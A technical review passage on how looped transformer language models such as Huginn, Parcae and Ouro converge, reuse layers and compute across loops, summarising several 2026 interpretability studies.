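A looped transformer reads the whole text at once and then passes it through the same stack of layers again and again. If $e$ is the embedded text and $h^{(r)}$ holds the vectors for all its words after loop $r$, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = F(h^{(r)}, e)$$

Fixed-point analysis suits looping better than it suits reading word by word, because $e$ stays the same from loop to loop. However, not every looped model receives $e$ at every loop. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) distinguish models such as Huginn and Parcae, which receive the text again at every loop, from models such as Ouro, which receive it once and have to carry it in the state.

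In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran Huginn, Parcae, Ouro and a Llama model converted into a looped model on 256 mathematics problems. They measured how far each layer's state was from its state after 128 loops. This distance shrank quickly in every model except Ouro.

Each layer settles at its own fixed point. If a full pass through the stack returns the state to where it started, then so does a full pass that starts at the second or third layer. The state therefore follows the same cycle in every loop.

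Blayney and colleagues also compared the stages of computation in each loop to those in ordinary transformers, where early layers tend to mix information between words and late ones refine the prediction of the next word. They measured mixing by how evenly each layer spreads its attention. Ouro went through stages like those of an ordinary Llama in every loop, though it had learned them from scratch. Parcae's stages matched those of a version trained with a single loop, and the converted Llama repeated the middle stages of the original. Huginn's stages did not resemble those of any ordinary model they knew.

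These findings all describe states. An attention score measures how widely a layer gathers information, but not what the layer does with that information. In the models that converge, a layer that receives the same input in every loop has to produce the same attention pattern, so the repetition is not a separate finding.

### Evidence about the update

Another of Blayney and colleagues' experiments tests a property of the update directly. Leaving out its nonlinear part, the update of a model like Parcae is

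$$h^{(r+1)} \approx A\,h^{(r)} + B\,e$$

and the state can settle only if the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is below 1 in size. They replaced $A$ with a single number $\rho$ and trained small models that differed only in its value, using at most 16 loops. With $\rho = 0.25$, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond the trained number of loops. This establishes a cause of stability, but it doesn't reveal what the loops compute, and Blayney and colleagues leave open whether such stability helps or restricts reasoning.

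Even in a model that settles, different tokens settle after different numbers of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% in every further loop. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14. A single distance for the whole text hides these differences. But these measurements again describe only the states, and don't explain why one token takes longer than another.

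A practical shortcut gives stronger evidence about what the model uses. As a looped model generates each new word, it attends to stored vectors from earlier words, normally a separate set for each loop. Huang and colleagues cite a test that kept only the final set and used it in every loop. Huginn solved almost as many mathematics problems as before, but Ouro's accuracy collapsed. Ouro therefore depends on the intermediate states of earlier words much more than Huginn does. Training affects this dependence, as does architecture. In a model that Huang and colleagues trained with a fixed number of loops, the same replacement cut accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%.

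They also trained a separate network to predict the settled state of a prompt directly, without most of the loops. Its average score on a set of benchmarks was 1.0 to 4.5 points below the original's. A different computation can lead to nearly the same end state, so we can't infer the loops' computation from their end state alone.

Some studies examine the intermediate steps of the computation. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that a fully looped model tolerates changes to the order of its layers less well than a model that had grown deeper during training. The order of operations within the loop therefore matters, but this result alone doesn't identify the operations. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) comes closer to identifying an algorithm. It traces the influence of training examples to individual loops, which in one case revealed a periodic pattern.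 It also follows the state at the answer position from loop to loop and uses this to build a small, interpretable circuit as a proxy for the computation. The paper concludes that, for certain kinds of problem, looped transformers can carry out finite-state algorithms that work on longer inputs.

It is unclear how far this applies to the largest looped models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, trained one with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for each token. It applies each layer twice before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack. The state never returns to the first layer after leaving it, so it can't follow the cycles that Blayney and colleagues describe. Two applications also give each layer little chance to reach a fixed point. Explaining such a model would require finding out what the second application of a layer changes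 that the first did not.
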